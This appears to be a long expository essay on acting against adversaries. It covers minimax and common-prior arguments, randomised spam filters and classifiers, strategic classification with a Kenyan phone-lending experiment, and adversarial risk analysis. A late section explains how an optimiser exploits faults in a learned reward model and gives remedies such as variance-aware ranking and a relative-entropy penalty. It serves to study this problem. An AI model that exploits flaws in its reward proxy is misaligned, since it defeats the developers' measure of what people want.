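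Aumann and Dreze (2008), in *Rational Expectations in Games*, kept expected utility and restricted the players' beliefs instead. They asked what payoff a player should expect if rationality is common knowledge and the players have a common prior. A common prior is a single probability distribution that both players derive their beliefs from. It covers everything that might happen, including what each player might privately learn. Players with a common prior can disagree only because they have different information. Aumann and Dreze proved that in a two-person zero-sum game, the only expectation that fits these conditions is the value of the game.

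This follows from an averaging argument. Whatever the owner believes about the mail, the better filter for that belief has an expected loss of at most 25, since $10 + 30p$ and $30 - 10p$ cannot both exceed 25. Whatever the spammer believes about the filter, the better kind of spam for that belief has an expected loss of at least 25. With a common prior, the owner's expected loss, averaged over everything the owner might have learned, equals the spammer's corresponding average, because both are averages of the same loss under the same distribution. So both averages are 25. Even a well-informed owner cannot expect to lose less than 25, because the owner never expects to lose more, whatever the information, and the average would fall below 25.

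An owner who expects a loss of exactly 25 must believe that $p = 1/2$, and at that belief the filters have the same expected loss. Aumann and Dreze therefore establish what loss the owner should expect, but not which filter to choose.

The averaging argument doesn't depend on what either side thinks about the other's rationality, so common knowledge of rationality looks unnecessary. Hellman (2013), in *Weakly rational expectations*, proved that it is unnecessary for games in general. Hellman requires a probability distribution over situations. Both players must act rationally in every situation with positive probability, and each player's beliefs about what both will do must average out to the probabilities the distribution gives. The players need not agree about each other's beliefs. In one of his examples, a player even assigns some probability to the opponent being irrational. The possible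 expectations are exactly those that Aumann and Dreze found, so in a zero-sum game the players still expect the value of the game.

The remaining doubtful premise is that the players' beliefs agree. Hédoin (2016), in *Game Theory, Game Situations and Rational Expectations*, describes a common prior as a possibly tacit agreement about the fundamental features of the social world, and finds even his own philosophical defence of it "not entirely convincing". A spammer and the owner of a filter seem unlikely to share such an agreement. Suppose the owner has years of records and puts $p$ at 0.1, while the spammer has heard a rumour and is sure the owner will use filter B. The owner installs A, expecting a loss of 13, and the spammer sends stock phrases, expecting to cause a loss of 30. The spammer is wrong about the filter, but both have chosen rationally given their beliefs.

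### Axioms for minimax play

Brandl and Brandt derive minimax play itself (maximin, in their terms, since they count gains instead of losses). They consider rules that take the payoffs of any zero-sum game and recommend strategies to each player, and they impose three axioms:

- **Consequentialism.** Only payoffs matter, so adding an exact copy of an action changes nothing except how a player may divide probability among the copies.
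- **Consistency.** If the same pair of strategies is right in two games, it is still right when a coin toss decides which of the two the players are in.
- **Rationality.** Nobody plays a dominated action.

Each axiom looks mild, but together they leave only minimax strategies. Suppose a rule prescribes that the owner install B and the spammer send links. The spammer would do better with stock phrases, but sending links is not dominated, so the rule does not yet break any axiom.

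The owner now chooses among six numbered slots. Slot 1 holds B, and chance decides which of the other five holds A, with identical copies of B in the remaining four. By consequentialism, the owner may still put all the probability on slot 1, and the spammer still sends links. This advice is the same for every arrangement, so by consistency it is the same before anyone knows the arrangement. Each of slots 2 to 6 then holds B with probability 4/5 and A with probability 1/5, which gives the following expected losses.

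| | Stock phrases | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 30 | 20 |
| Each of slots 2 to 6 | 26 | 24 |

Stock phrases now cause a larger loss than links, whichever slot the owner picks. Under the rule, the spammer still sends links, a dominated action, so the rule violates rationality. Brandl and Brandt's general proof uses the same argument for any strategies that are not minimax.

The axioms also rule out the principle of insufficient reason, which gives every kind of spam the same probability. If links are divided into two kinds that each filter treats the same way, there are three kinds of spam, and the total probability of links rises from 1/2 to 2/3. An owner who was indifferent between the filters now prefers B, although only the labels have changed.

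The theorem is good support for minimax as general advice to both players when they know only the payoffs, but it gives much less support to an expected-utility maximiser who has evidence about the opponent. A rule of this kind uses only the payoffs. Relabelling the spammer's options cannot change the resulting strategy, so an owner who knows that this spammer has always favoured links cannot use that knowledge. Consistency also applies to both players' strategies together, from what Brandl and Brandt call "the perspective of an outside observer". A single decision-maker might find it more natural to consider only their own side, and minimax play violates that version of the axiom. In the counterexample, the same mixture is minimax in two games, but when a coin toss decides which game is played, one of the two actions is better whatever the opponent does.

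### An opponent who predicts

A less formal argument for minimax play starts from the assumption that the spammer will correctly predict the owner's strategy, and so will know the expected loss that each of his replies would cause. He can always cause an expected loss of 25 by sending each kind of spam half the time, so he will never choose a reply that causes less. No strategy can therefore give the owner an expected loss below 25. The 1/4 mixture never gives an expected loss above 25, so it is at least as good as any other strategy.

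This is the earlier argument about an attacker who moves second, except that the spammer now predicts the filter instead of observing it. Installing a filter caused the spam to change when the spammer could observe it, but it cannot cause a prediction that the spammer made last week. An owner who counts only the effects of installing A will treat the mail as already fixed and go back to a single $p$. An owner who asks how likely links are given that they install A can accept the argument. The philosophical dispute about acts that are merely evidence for a state therefore matters here, although it did not matter when the spammer could look.

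The premise is plausible. A spammer who knows how the owner trains filters and has similar data could train a copy to see which filter the owner is likely to choose. If the owner chose between filters by flipping a coin, the spammer could not predict the result this way, though he might learn that the owner flips a coin.

### Beliefs about a particular spammer

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, thought it was a mistake to search for a uniquely rational way to play. They thought a player should form probabilities for the opponent's moves and maximise expected utility, as with any other uncertain event. No rule of rationality dictates those probabilities. *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998) summarises their position as treating the other players' rationality, desires and beliefs as empirical questions, on which a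 player should use all the available evidence about how they behave. Rational people who follow this advice need not end up in a Nash equilibrium. Kadane and Larkey also thought that theorists overrate the distinction between zero-sum and other games and underrate the distinction between playing once and playing repeatedly.

John Harsanyi replied in the same journal that rejecting game theory's recommendations means "throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect complete rationality.

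In the two-filter game, that information helps the owner less than Harsanyi suggests. Common knowledge of rationality allows every value of $p$ from 0 to 1. To conclude that $p$ is one half, the owner must also assume a common prior or something close to it, which does not follow from the spammer's rationality. So Kadane and Larkey are right that the owner has to find $p$ by some other means.

Harsanyi's second point is stronger. Suppose 30% of the spam in the records contained links, so that A's expected loss would be 19 and B's 27. An owner who trusts the records installs A. But a clever spammer might anticipate that and put links in every message, in which case A's loss would be 40. If the owner gives this a probability of $e$, the overall probability of links is $0.3(1-e) + e$, which passes one half when $e$ is about 0.29. Thinking about the spammer's reasoning has changed the owner's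 estimate, as Harsanyi said it should, and the owner then acts on the estimate, as Kadane and Larkey recommend. The mixture is never strictly better than both filters in this calculation. Adversarial risk analysis addresses how to estimate $e$ when the spammer's goals are also uncertain.

### When a coin helps

The mixture's advantage depends entirely on who settles the distribution and what they know. The table below compares it with the two filters.

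| What settles the mail | A | B | A with probability 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spammer who knows the owner's policy but not how the coin fell | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| A spammer who sees the installed filter | 40 | 30 | 32.5 |
| Nature, $p = 0.1$ | 13 | 29 | 25 |
| Nature, $p = 0.5$ | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Nature, $p = 0.9$ | 37 | 21 | 25 |

Against a hostile spammer, choosing the filter by a secret coin toss lowers the worst-case expected loss from 30 to 25. The owner can safely publish the policy, including the 1/4 probability of running A, as long as the result of each toss stays secret until the mail has been sent. If the spammer learns the result, he sends links when A is running and stock phrases when B is, and the expected loss is $40/4 + 3 \times 30/4 = 32.5$, which is worse than the 30 from always running B. If the owner tosses once and keeps the chosen filter for a month, the spammer can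 probably find out which one is running by sending himself two test messages. Tossing again for every message avoids this, because the spammer can then learn only the frequencies from his tests, and he may already know those.

Nature differs because it does not respond to the policy. For any fixed $p$, the mixture's expected loss is a weighted average of the losses of A and B and is never lower than the smaller of the two, so an owner with a definite belief about nature never gains by tossing a coin to choose between them.

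### Before or after the coin lands

People with no definite belief about nature can use maxmin expected utility, which ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions, or in terms of loss, by their highest expected loss. If such a person allows $p$ to be anything from 0 to 1, is the coin worth tossing?

In 1961 Howard Raiffa replied to a thought experiment of Ellsberg's by proposing that people choose their bet with a coin. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) ran a version of the experiment in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red. Another holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, in unknown proportions. A person may bet on white, green or yellow. Many people bet on white, which wins with a known probability of 49%. No probability they could assign to green makes white the best bet, because either green or yellow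 must have a chance of at least 50%. Following Raiffa, they could toss a fair coin and bet on green if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. This wins with a known probability of 50%, whatever the proportions in the second urn, which is better than white's 49%.

For the two filters, Raiffa's reasoning gives the mixture a worst case of 25, because it has an expected loss of 25 under each distribution. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, points out another way to evaluate a toss, which he considers equally natural. Wait until the coin has landed, take the worst case of whichever filter it picked, and then average. That gives $40/4 + 3 \times 30/4 = 32.5$, so the chooser prefers B without a coin. Saito proposes a parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for how far a person believes that randomising removes the uncertainty. In terms of the filters,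 the mixture is worth

$$25\delta + 32.5(1 - \delta) = 32.5 - 7.5\delta,$$

which beats B's 30 when $\delta$ exceeds 1/3.

A spammer who sees the filter also achieves 32.5, and for the same reason. The chooser gets this number by supposing that links are certain if the coin picks A and that stock phrases are certain if it picks B. That assumption is reasonable about a spy but strange about nature. Saito regards both evaluations as legitimate, and suggests that the later one makes more sense if the uncertain event happens after the toss. But the order in time should not matter if nothing connects the coin to the event, so a learner who believes they are unconnected should use 25.

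A better objection to Raiffa, which Saito also raises, concerns commitment. Suppose the coin toss selects A. The owner now faces a worst case of 40 but could still install B, whose worst case is 30. A maxmin chooser who reconsiders will override the toss whenever it selects A, and so will always end up with B. Kuzmics and colleagues describe the same temptation in the urn problem, where the person wants to toss again and again. Only someone who can commit to the result can use the mixture, for instance by letting a program install the filter.

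Ambiguity aversion is hard to distinguish from expected utility in someone who can randomise and commit. Kuzmics proved in 2017, using results of Wald's, that any choice such a person makes that fits the usual models of ambiguity aversion also fits expected utility under some single probability distribution. In the filter example, the 1/4 mixture is the maxmin choice when randomising is allowed, and it is also one of the best choices for someone who believes that $p = 1/2$.

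The experiment tested whether people accept Raiffa's hedge after thinking about it. Some participants could choose a coin bet that the experimenters would carry out for them, and others could bet only on one of the three colours. Some watched two short videos, one describing the coin bet in Raiffa's way, ball by ball, and one describing it after each fall of the coin. Among people who could choose the coin bet, 37% bet on white without the videos and 23% with both. Among those who could not, the share rose from 45% to 58%. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that many people find ambiguity aversion appealing on reflection but would like someone else to toss the coin and hold them to the result. Each group had fewer than 61 people, and neither shift is conclusive on its own (the fall has a p-value of 0.057). There is much stronger evidence for the gap between the two groups that saw both videos,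 23% against 58%, although the researchers had not planned to test it. This gap suggests that commitment matters in practice. The coin bet was plainly better than white, so the 23% who still chose white suggest that some people were confused.

### Randomised classifiers

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) found the same circle of replies in a much larger game, in which one side picks a classifier and the other alters its inputs. They proved that the game has no Nash equilibrium if both sides must choose deterministically, and that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one does better. They then built a classifier that picks at random among several. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, it classified 55% of images correctly under a strong attack adapted to the defence, compared with 42% for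 adversarial training. The attacker was like the spammer who knows the policy but not the result of the coin toss, so the comparison is a fair test of how much keeping the draw secret can help. An attacker who could see the draw before altering the input would face an ordinary fixed classifier.

Randomising helps only when the learner cannot blend the options. If the loss is a convex function of a model's parameters, then under every distribution a model with the averaged parameters of two others has a loss no higher than the average of their losses, so using it instead of tossing a coin between them never hurts. The owner of the two filters has no such intermediate model. Work on distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the largest expected loss over distributions near a reference one, has reached a similar conclusion. *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally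 robust risk averse network interdiction* (2020) notes that randomising can help when such problems are not convex, and finds a significant benefit for a planner who blocks routes through a network. *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023) reviews further cases, including decisions in whole numbers and a shop's choice of which products to stock. Where nature settles the distribution, these gains are improvements in a worst case that the planner calculates before the coin lands. A planner with a definite belief about demand would see no gain.

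The learner can sometimes keep the benefit of randomizing without making a new random draw for each input. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a procedure that draws classifiers at random in advance, fixes them, and labels each input by their majority vote. With enough draws, the fixed classifier's loss under attack is, with high probability, closely related to that of the random one. People whose medical scans or loan applications are being classified may well prefer this, since the same input always gets the same label.

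A majority vote does not help with the two filters. Most of the draws are B, so the vote always follows B, the spammer sends stock phrases, and the worst case goes back to 30. Voting over many draws makes a classifier almost always right on inputs it already gets right more than half the time, and almost always wrong on those it gets right less than half the time. The owner's mixture catches stock phrases only when A is drawn, a quarter of the time, and the owner can preserve that quarter only with a random draw that the spammer cannot see.

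Randomising can also deter people from gaming a classifier. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) analyses an even mixture of two classifiers by sorting people according to whether they can game one or both, and whether they can do so at low cost. Suppose approval is worth 2 to an applicant and changing the application enough to satisfy one classifier costs 1.5. If that classifier is certain to decide, the change is worth making. If it decides only half the time and the other would reject the applicant either way, the expected benefit falls to 1 and the change is no longer worth making. Randomising does not deter an applicant who can satisfy both classifiers for 1.5.

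## Users, attackers and optimisers with aims of their own

A spammer usually wants money, and the spam that earns the most may not be the spam that causes the filter's owner the largest loss. For example, readers might stop opening spam when they get a lot of it, so a few messages that get past the filter would earn more than many would. The table shows the spammer's earnings in this example, in arbitrary units, alongside the owner's losses from the two filters.

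| | Distribution 1 (stock phrases) | Distribution 2 (links) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | owner loses 10, spammer earns 3 | owner loses 40, spammer earns 1 |
| Filter B | owner loses 30, spammer earns 1 | owner loses 20, spammer earns 2 |

A spammer who can see the filter responds to A with stock phrases, and the owner loses 10; he responds to B with links, and the owner loses 20. An owner who foresees this installs A. The minimax rule still picks B, because B's worst-case loss is 30 and A's is 40, so an owner who follows the rule loses 10 more. In terms of the earlier inequality, $p_A = 0$ and $p_B = 1$, so $3p_A + p_B = 1$, and B is the better choice only when this sum exceeds 2.

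B's guarantee still holds, since no spam can make its loss exceed 30. But the rule compares a loss of 40 with a loss of 30, and this spammer would not choose to cause either.

The owner may be unsure what the spammer wants. If $h$ is the probability that the spammer wants to do damage rather than make money, filter A has an expected loss of $10 + 30h$ and filter B has one of $20 + 10h$. B is better only when $h$ exceeds one half.

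### What exact opposition requires

Game theorists call a two-person game adversarial if, whenever one player prefers one outcome to another, the other player has the reverse preference. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, proved that in such a game each player's utility is a rescaled negative of the other's:

$$u_2 = -\alpha u_1 + \beta, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

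If two players' preferences are opposed, even over randomised outcomes, changing the units of one player's utility makes the game zero-sum. Game theorists had relied on this since the 1950s, and Khan and colleagues gave the most general proof so far. The theorem assumes that both players can randomise and that they care about expected utility. The requirement that their preferences be opposed over randomised outcomes is much stronger than it looks.

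The owner and the spammer can prefer the same situation even when more harm to the owner always means more money for the spammer. Suppose the spammer earns 0, 1, 2 and 10 when the owner loses 10, 20, 30 and 40. If the owner runs A and the spammer tosses a coin between stock phrases and links, the owner's expected loss is 25 and the spammer's expected earnings are 5. If the owner runs B and the spammer sends stock phrases, the owner loses 30 and the spammer earns 2, so both prefer the first situation.

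Joseph Kadane's 1985 paper *Note—Opposition of Interest in Subjective Bayesian Theory* adds a condition on beliefs. Two players who have definite beliefs and maximise expected utility have diametrically opposed interests only if their utilities sum to zero on some scale and they assign the same probability to every uncertain event. Otherwise, both would welcome some gambles. Say the owner thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 20% and the spammer thinks it is 80%. Instead of a sure loss of 20, the owner could accept a loss of 30 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. The owner then expects to lose 14 and the spammer expects to inflict a loss of 26, so both prefer the gamble.

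Few real opponents can meet these conditions, but an attacker who moves second can justify the minimax rule without coming close to meeting them. With earnings of 0, 1, 2 and 10, the spammer still responds to A with links and to B with stock phrases, so the owner should install B. The derivation requires only that, for each model, the attacker prefers the distribution that gives the learner the highest loss. The spammer in the first table does not meet even this weaker condition.

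### Applicants who want to be accepted

Strategic users, who change their own data to get a better decision from a model, usually fail this test too. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school that selected pupils by the number of books their parents own would give parents a reason to buy books they don't plan to read.

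In their model the learner publishes a classifier $f$, with $f(x) = 1$ if it accepts someone with features $x$ and $f(x) = -1$ if it rejects them. The user can present different features $x'$ at a cost $c(x, x')$, and chooses $x'$ to maximise

$$f(x') - c(x, x').$$

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to a user. A rejected user therefore makes the lowest-cost change that leads to acceptance if that cost is less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing. The learner's goal is to classify users correctly according to their original features.

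Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose score reaches a published cutoff. Applicants' honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and only those with honest scores of 5 or more would repay. Raising a score costs the applicant 1 per point, and a loan is worth 2 to them. If the cutoff is 5, applicants between 3 and 5 raise their scores to 5, and the lender wrongly accepts this 20% of applicants. If the cutoff is 7, only applicants with honest scores above 5 get loans, so the lender makes no mistakes.

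Hostile applicants with the same abilities would instead try to get whichever decision was wrong in their case, so those who could repay would lower their scores to be refused. The table compares the two kinds of applicant.

| Cutoff | Wrong decisions, applicants who want a loan | Wrong decisions, hostile applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 6 | 10% | 40% |
| 7 | 0% | 40% |
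| 8 | 10% | 50% |

A minimax lender who takes the worst case over every change an applicant could feasibly make has no reason to prefer a cutoff of 7 to a cutoff of 3. With real applicants, the error rate is zero at 7 and 40% at 3. Hardt and colleagues similarly say that zero-sum games do not suit the problem, because both sides should be pleased when a good student gets into a good college.

A cutoff of 7 makes applicants between 5 and 7, who would repay, spend up to 2 each on raising their scores, and the lender's accuracy does not reflect this spending. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) is about another way to influence applicants, the risk of an audit. Suppose the lender keeps the cutoff at 5, audits half of the applications, and refuses anyone caught with an altered score. Altering a score is then worth only 1 on average, so only applicants between 4 and 5 try it,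 and half of them succeed. The lender gets 5% of decisions wrong, but no applicant who would repay has to alter anything. Whether this is better than a cutoff of 7 depends on what the audits cost.

Finding the best classifier is easy for some cost functions and hard for others. Hardt and colleagues concentrate on cost functions that give every set of features a score and charge the user the difference between the new score and the old. Users can then move freely between features with the same score, so the learner loses nothing by accepting everyone above some cutoff score. It only has to try different cutoffs on labelled examples, allowing for the shift of 2. This takes little computation, even when the true rule for who deserves acceptance is computationally hard to learn. For general cost functions, getting close to the best possible accuracy is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity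 of Performative Prediction* (2026) strengthens this result by showing that no efficient method can find even a local optimum unless P and PLS, two classes of problems that computer scientists believe to be different, are the same.

The learner also needs a cost function, which measures how hard it is to make each change. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a cost function that was only roughly right. Their method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when the spammers gamed the classifier only a little.

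### Users who want a correct prediction

Some users want the same thing as the learner. A shopper gains nothing from a recommender that thinks they like every coat. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, describe hostile, gaming and helpful users with a single model. Let $y$ be a person's correct label, 1 or −1, and let $z$ be the label that the person tries to get. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, and users who can move their features a distance of up to 2, the training loss is

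$$\max\{0,\ 1 - y\,(w^{\top}x + 2z\lVert w \rVert)\}.$$

Without the term containing $z$, this is a standard loss that penalises a classifier for being wrong or only narrowly right. The extra term accounts for how far the user will move.

- Someone applying for a loan has $z = 1$ whatever the correct label, so the term raises everyone's score by the same amount and the learner compensates with a higher cutoff.
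- A hostile user has $z = -y$, and the term counts against the classifier on every example.
- A user who wants a correct prediction and knows the right label has $z = y$, and the term counts in the classifier's favour on every example.

Levanon and Rosenfeld tested the case where users help the learner, using ratings of 300 coats by 290 shoppers. They simulated shoppers who adjusted their own profiles until the recommender's predictions fitted their past ratings. A recommender trained to expect these adjustments did 6.4% better than one with standard training when each shopper had 24 past ratings, and 5.7% better with 12. With two other kinds of simulated shopper, the gains were about 3.8%. Real shoppers might put much less effort into their profiles. A minimax learner would still be wrong in principle, because it would defend against changes that improve its predictions, and might keep its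 model secret from people who would use the knowledge to help.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it later receives. A common response is to retrain on the new data. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives no reason to change it. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller loss when each is tested on the data it would produce.

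The lender can reach a stable cutoff that is not optimal. At a cutoff of 5, applicants crowd at exactly 5, and nearly all of that crowd will fail to repay. The lender learns this and sets the next cutoff just above 5, and applicants crowd at the new cutoff. As the cutoff rises, a larger share of the crowd would repay. At 6, half of them would, so rejecting the crowd would cause as many mistakes as accepting it. Retraining stops there because no other cutoff does better on the data the lender sees, even though 10% of decisions are wrong. A lender who anticipated how applicants would react to each cutoff would have chosen 7 and made no mistakes.

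### A field experiment in Kenya

The lender in this example knows what it costs an applicant to raise their score by a point. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, measured such costs in Kenya, where 27% of adults had a loan from apps that assess people by how they use their phones. Regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they paid people according to what an app predicted about them.

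In an experiment in Nairobi, 1,557 smartphone owners were asked to keep an app on their phones for about 16 weeks. In some weeks they had no reason to change their behaviour, and in others the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call. The number of texts people sent was 49 times more responsive to payment than the number of people they called during working hours. People at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

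Björkegren and colleagues assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. If a rule pays $\beta$ for each unit and the cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}c$ times the squared change, a person shifts the behaviour by $\beta/c$. They then chose payments to fit the behaviour they expected after this shift. To predict income, the standard method (LASSO, a regression that keeps only a few predictors) deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and paid 0.625 cents for each call made. The adjusted rule cut the deduction for each text to 0.107 cents, mostly replaced it with a deduction for evening texts, and paid 0.542 cents for each call.

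In the last part of the experiment, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had a high income. Only some of them learned the exact rule. The table gives the typical payment error in dollars.

| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody changes behaviour | 3.574 | 3.583 |
| Rule kept secret | 3.549 | 3.525 |
| Rule disclosed | 3.675 | 3.484 |

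The adjusted rule loses about a cent of accuracy if people behave as usual, but was about 5% more accurate once people knew the rule. Across all the characteristics the app tried to guess, it was 12% more accurate after disclosure. Disclosure reduced the performance of the standard rules by 17% on average and that of the adjusted rules by 6%. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), put these figures at 23% and 8%.

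The result for income alone is weak. The two disclosed rules were tested on only 90 and 74 person-weeks of data, and phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income. The adjusted rule did better when disclosed than when secret. Björkegren and colleagues say this is possible in theory, but it could easily be noise. The evidence that people respond much more to some payments than to others is much stronger, and a learner needs it to predict how they will respond.

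Differences between people limit what anticipation can achieve. If everyone can raise their score by 2, the lender raises the cutoff by 2 and makes no mistakes. If half the applicants can raise their score by 1 and the other half by 3, and the lender can't tell them apart, at least 10% of its decisions will be wrong wherever it sets the cutoff.

Björkegren and colleagues simulated dropping every behaviour that is easy to change, as a designer who distrusted users might. This sometimes removed so much useful information that predictions got worse. They also simulated repeated retraining, which came close to the adjusted rule after about four rounds and then deteriorated. For guessing intelligence, it ended up less accurate than before any retraining.

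### Estimating what an attacker wants

Criminals are unlikely to join an experiment that measures their costs, so defenders have to guess. Adversarial risk analysis is a method for doing this, and it applies the approach to opponents in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. In the method of Rios Insua and colleagues, the defender simulates attackers with a range of goals, beliefs and resources, and maximises expected utility against them.

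Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, complain that game theory tends to produce "pessimistic and expensive solutions" because it assumes the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible. They distinguish three things a defender may be uncertain about: how events will turn out once both sides have acted, what the opponent wants and believes, and how the opponent makes decisions. An opponent might look for an equilibrium, follow a habit, or try to think one step further than the defender.

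An ordinary spam filter can be easy to fool. Rios Insua and colleagues tested a naive Bayes filter, which combines the evidence from each word in a message, on a public collection of email. When the attacker could add one word that is common in legitimate mail and rare in spam, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1% and the share of spam that got through rose from 19% to 50%, with wide variation between runs.

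Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, designed a filter that considers where a message might have come from. Invented numbers show the idea. Let 40% of mail be spam, and let a message arrive that contains the word "meeting". Before any tampering, 2% of spam and 8% of legitimate mail looks exactly like this message, and another 15% of spam looks like it except that the word is missing. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the spammer adds the word to a message of that last kind. The two explanations then have weights of

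- $0.4 \times (0.02 + 0.15\pi) = 0.008 + 0.06\pi$ for spam,
- $0.6 \times 0.08 = 0.048$ for legitimate mail.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the filter should block the message when $\pi$ is above 2/3. An owner who ignores attackers sets $\pi = 0$, so the filter delivers the message, while one who is certain that the spammer will always add the word sets $\pi = 1$, so the filter blocks it.

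To estimate $\pi$, the owner repeatedly draws values for the spammer's gain from a delivered message, his cost of altering one, and his belief about how likely the filter is to block the altered version. The estimate is the share of draws in which adding the word is his best choice. The spammer's belief about the filter is the hardest part, because it depends on what he thinks the owner expects him to do. Naveiro and colleagues suggest following this chain of beliefs only as far as the owner has information, then using a vague distribution. As a simpler alternative, they centre the spammer's belief on the filter's probability that the message is spam. Banks and colleagues add that people rarely think more than two steps ahead, except in highly structured games such as chess.

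The owner's model of the spammer may be wrong, and Banks and colleagues accept that a wrong model will probably lead to a disappointing result. In the Kenyan study, 171 respondents, from economists to online workers, predicted how Kenyans would change their phone use. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulation, rules based on these guesses still did substantially better than the standard rule for one characteristic and about the same for the other. Rough guesses about ordinary people can therefore be useful, though people who hide their intentions are presumably harder to predict.

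A spammer could also exploit the model. If the owner settles on $\pi = 0.6$, the filter delivers messages containing "meeting". Spammers who notice this will add the word, and $\pi$ will rise towards 1. As before, the owner needs a probability that depends on the filter rather than one taken from old mail.

A patient attacker might behave harmlessly for a while to mislead the owner about his aims. In the two-filter example, a malicious spammer could pretend to want only money so that the owner installs A. The owner then loses 10 a week during the pretence, and 40 a week from the time the spammer attacks openly until the owner switches filters. If the owner had installed B, the spammer could have inflicted 30 a week throughout. He therefore does 20 less damage in each week of pretence and 10 more in each week of open attack, so the trick benefits him only if the owner takes more than twice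 as long to react as the pretence lasted. An owner who checks the mail every day has little to fear from it.

These objections are reasons to widen the distribution over attackers, but they don't justify returning to the minimax rule. Widening the distribution may raise $h$, the probability of malice, above one half. As in the earlier insurance calculation, the threshold is much lower where misplaced trust does far more harm than misplaced suspicion.

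### Optimising against a learned proxy

Sometimes the other party is a program that the learner set up. A reward model is a network trained on people's ratings to predict how much they would like a response. Developers use it as a proxy for those people, and an optimiser searches for responses that the model scores highly. Hardt and colleagues connect the gaming of classifiers with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their goal. An optimiser can have the same effect on a measure without wanting anything from the learner.

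An optimiser can find faults that random testing misses because it selects for high scores. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a fault that people would hate, and the reward model scores it above every sound response. A tester who reads 100 random responses has less than a 10% chance of seeing the fault. An optimiser that generates 1,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest score will return a faulty one 63% of the time. The reward model's average error hardly matters, because the optimiser selects responses that the model overrates.

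Optimising against a reward model resembles an attack on it, but an attacker would use a wider range of responses. An attacker would also accept a terrible response that the reward model correctly scores as terrible, which the optimiser never selects. The optimiser also passes over good responses that the model underrates, which wastes an opportunity but does no further harm. A developer who plans for the worst case over all possible responses would therefore guard against many that the optimiser will never choose.

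Selection often does more good than harm. Let a response have true quality $q$ and score $s = q + e$, where the error $e$ is independent of $q$, and let both follow bell curves centred on zero with variances $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$. The expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\, s.$$

If the variances are equal, half of a high score is error on average. With $\tau = 1$, the highest-scoring of 100 responses has an average score of about 3.5 and an average quality of about 1.8. The score overstates the response's quality, but the response is still much better than a typical one, whose quality is 0.

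The developer can also use the formula to find a remedy that does not involve a worst case, which is to rank responses by expected quality instead of raw score. With $\tau^2 = 4$, a score of 8 with an error variance of 1 implies an expected quality of 6.4, while a score of 9 with an error variance of 4 implies only 4.5, so the first response is the better choice despite its lower score. If the variances are right, the selected response is on average as good as its estimate. The remedy fails when the developer misjudges the errors, for example when no rated example contains a particular rare fault.

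Developers can also restrain the optimiser by penalising it for departing from the responses it would ordinarily give. If the penalty is $\kappa$ times the relative entropy between its new and its ordinary behaviour, the optimiser's best strategy is to multiply the ordinary probability of each response by $\exp(s/\kappa)$, where $s$ is the response's score, and rescale. The paper on financial stability has the same formula for attacks, with harm in place of the score. Suppose the faulty response has an ordinary probability of 0.1% and scores 10, while everything else scores 0. The optimiser then gives the faulty response with a probability of about 13% if $\kappa = 2$, and about 96% if $\kappa = 1$. A developer who can estimate how common such faults are can choose $\kappa$ by comparing expected losses.

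### Maximin play when both sides can gain

The minimax rule can also do well without a hostile opponent. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, study people who use it everywhere, including in games where both sides can gain. They count gains instead of losses, so the rule becomes maximin, which picks the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff. In one of their games, two maximin players earn 6.125 each, compared with 5.75 each in the only Nash equilibrium.

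Another of their games is easier to follow because neither player has to randomise. The game is symmetric, so the table needs only one player's payoffs.

| Own choice | Other player chooses x | Other player chooses y | Other player chooses z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The lowest payoffs from x, y and z are 1, 3 and 4, so a maximin player chooses z. Two maximin players earn 6 each. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both players choose y and earn 5 each. If a maximin player meets someone who plays y, the maximin player gets 4 and the other gets 3.

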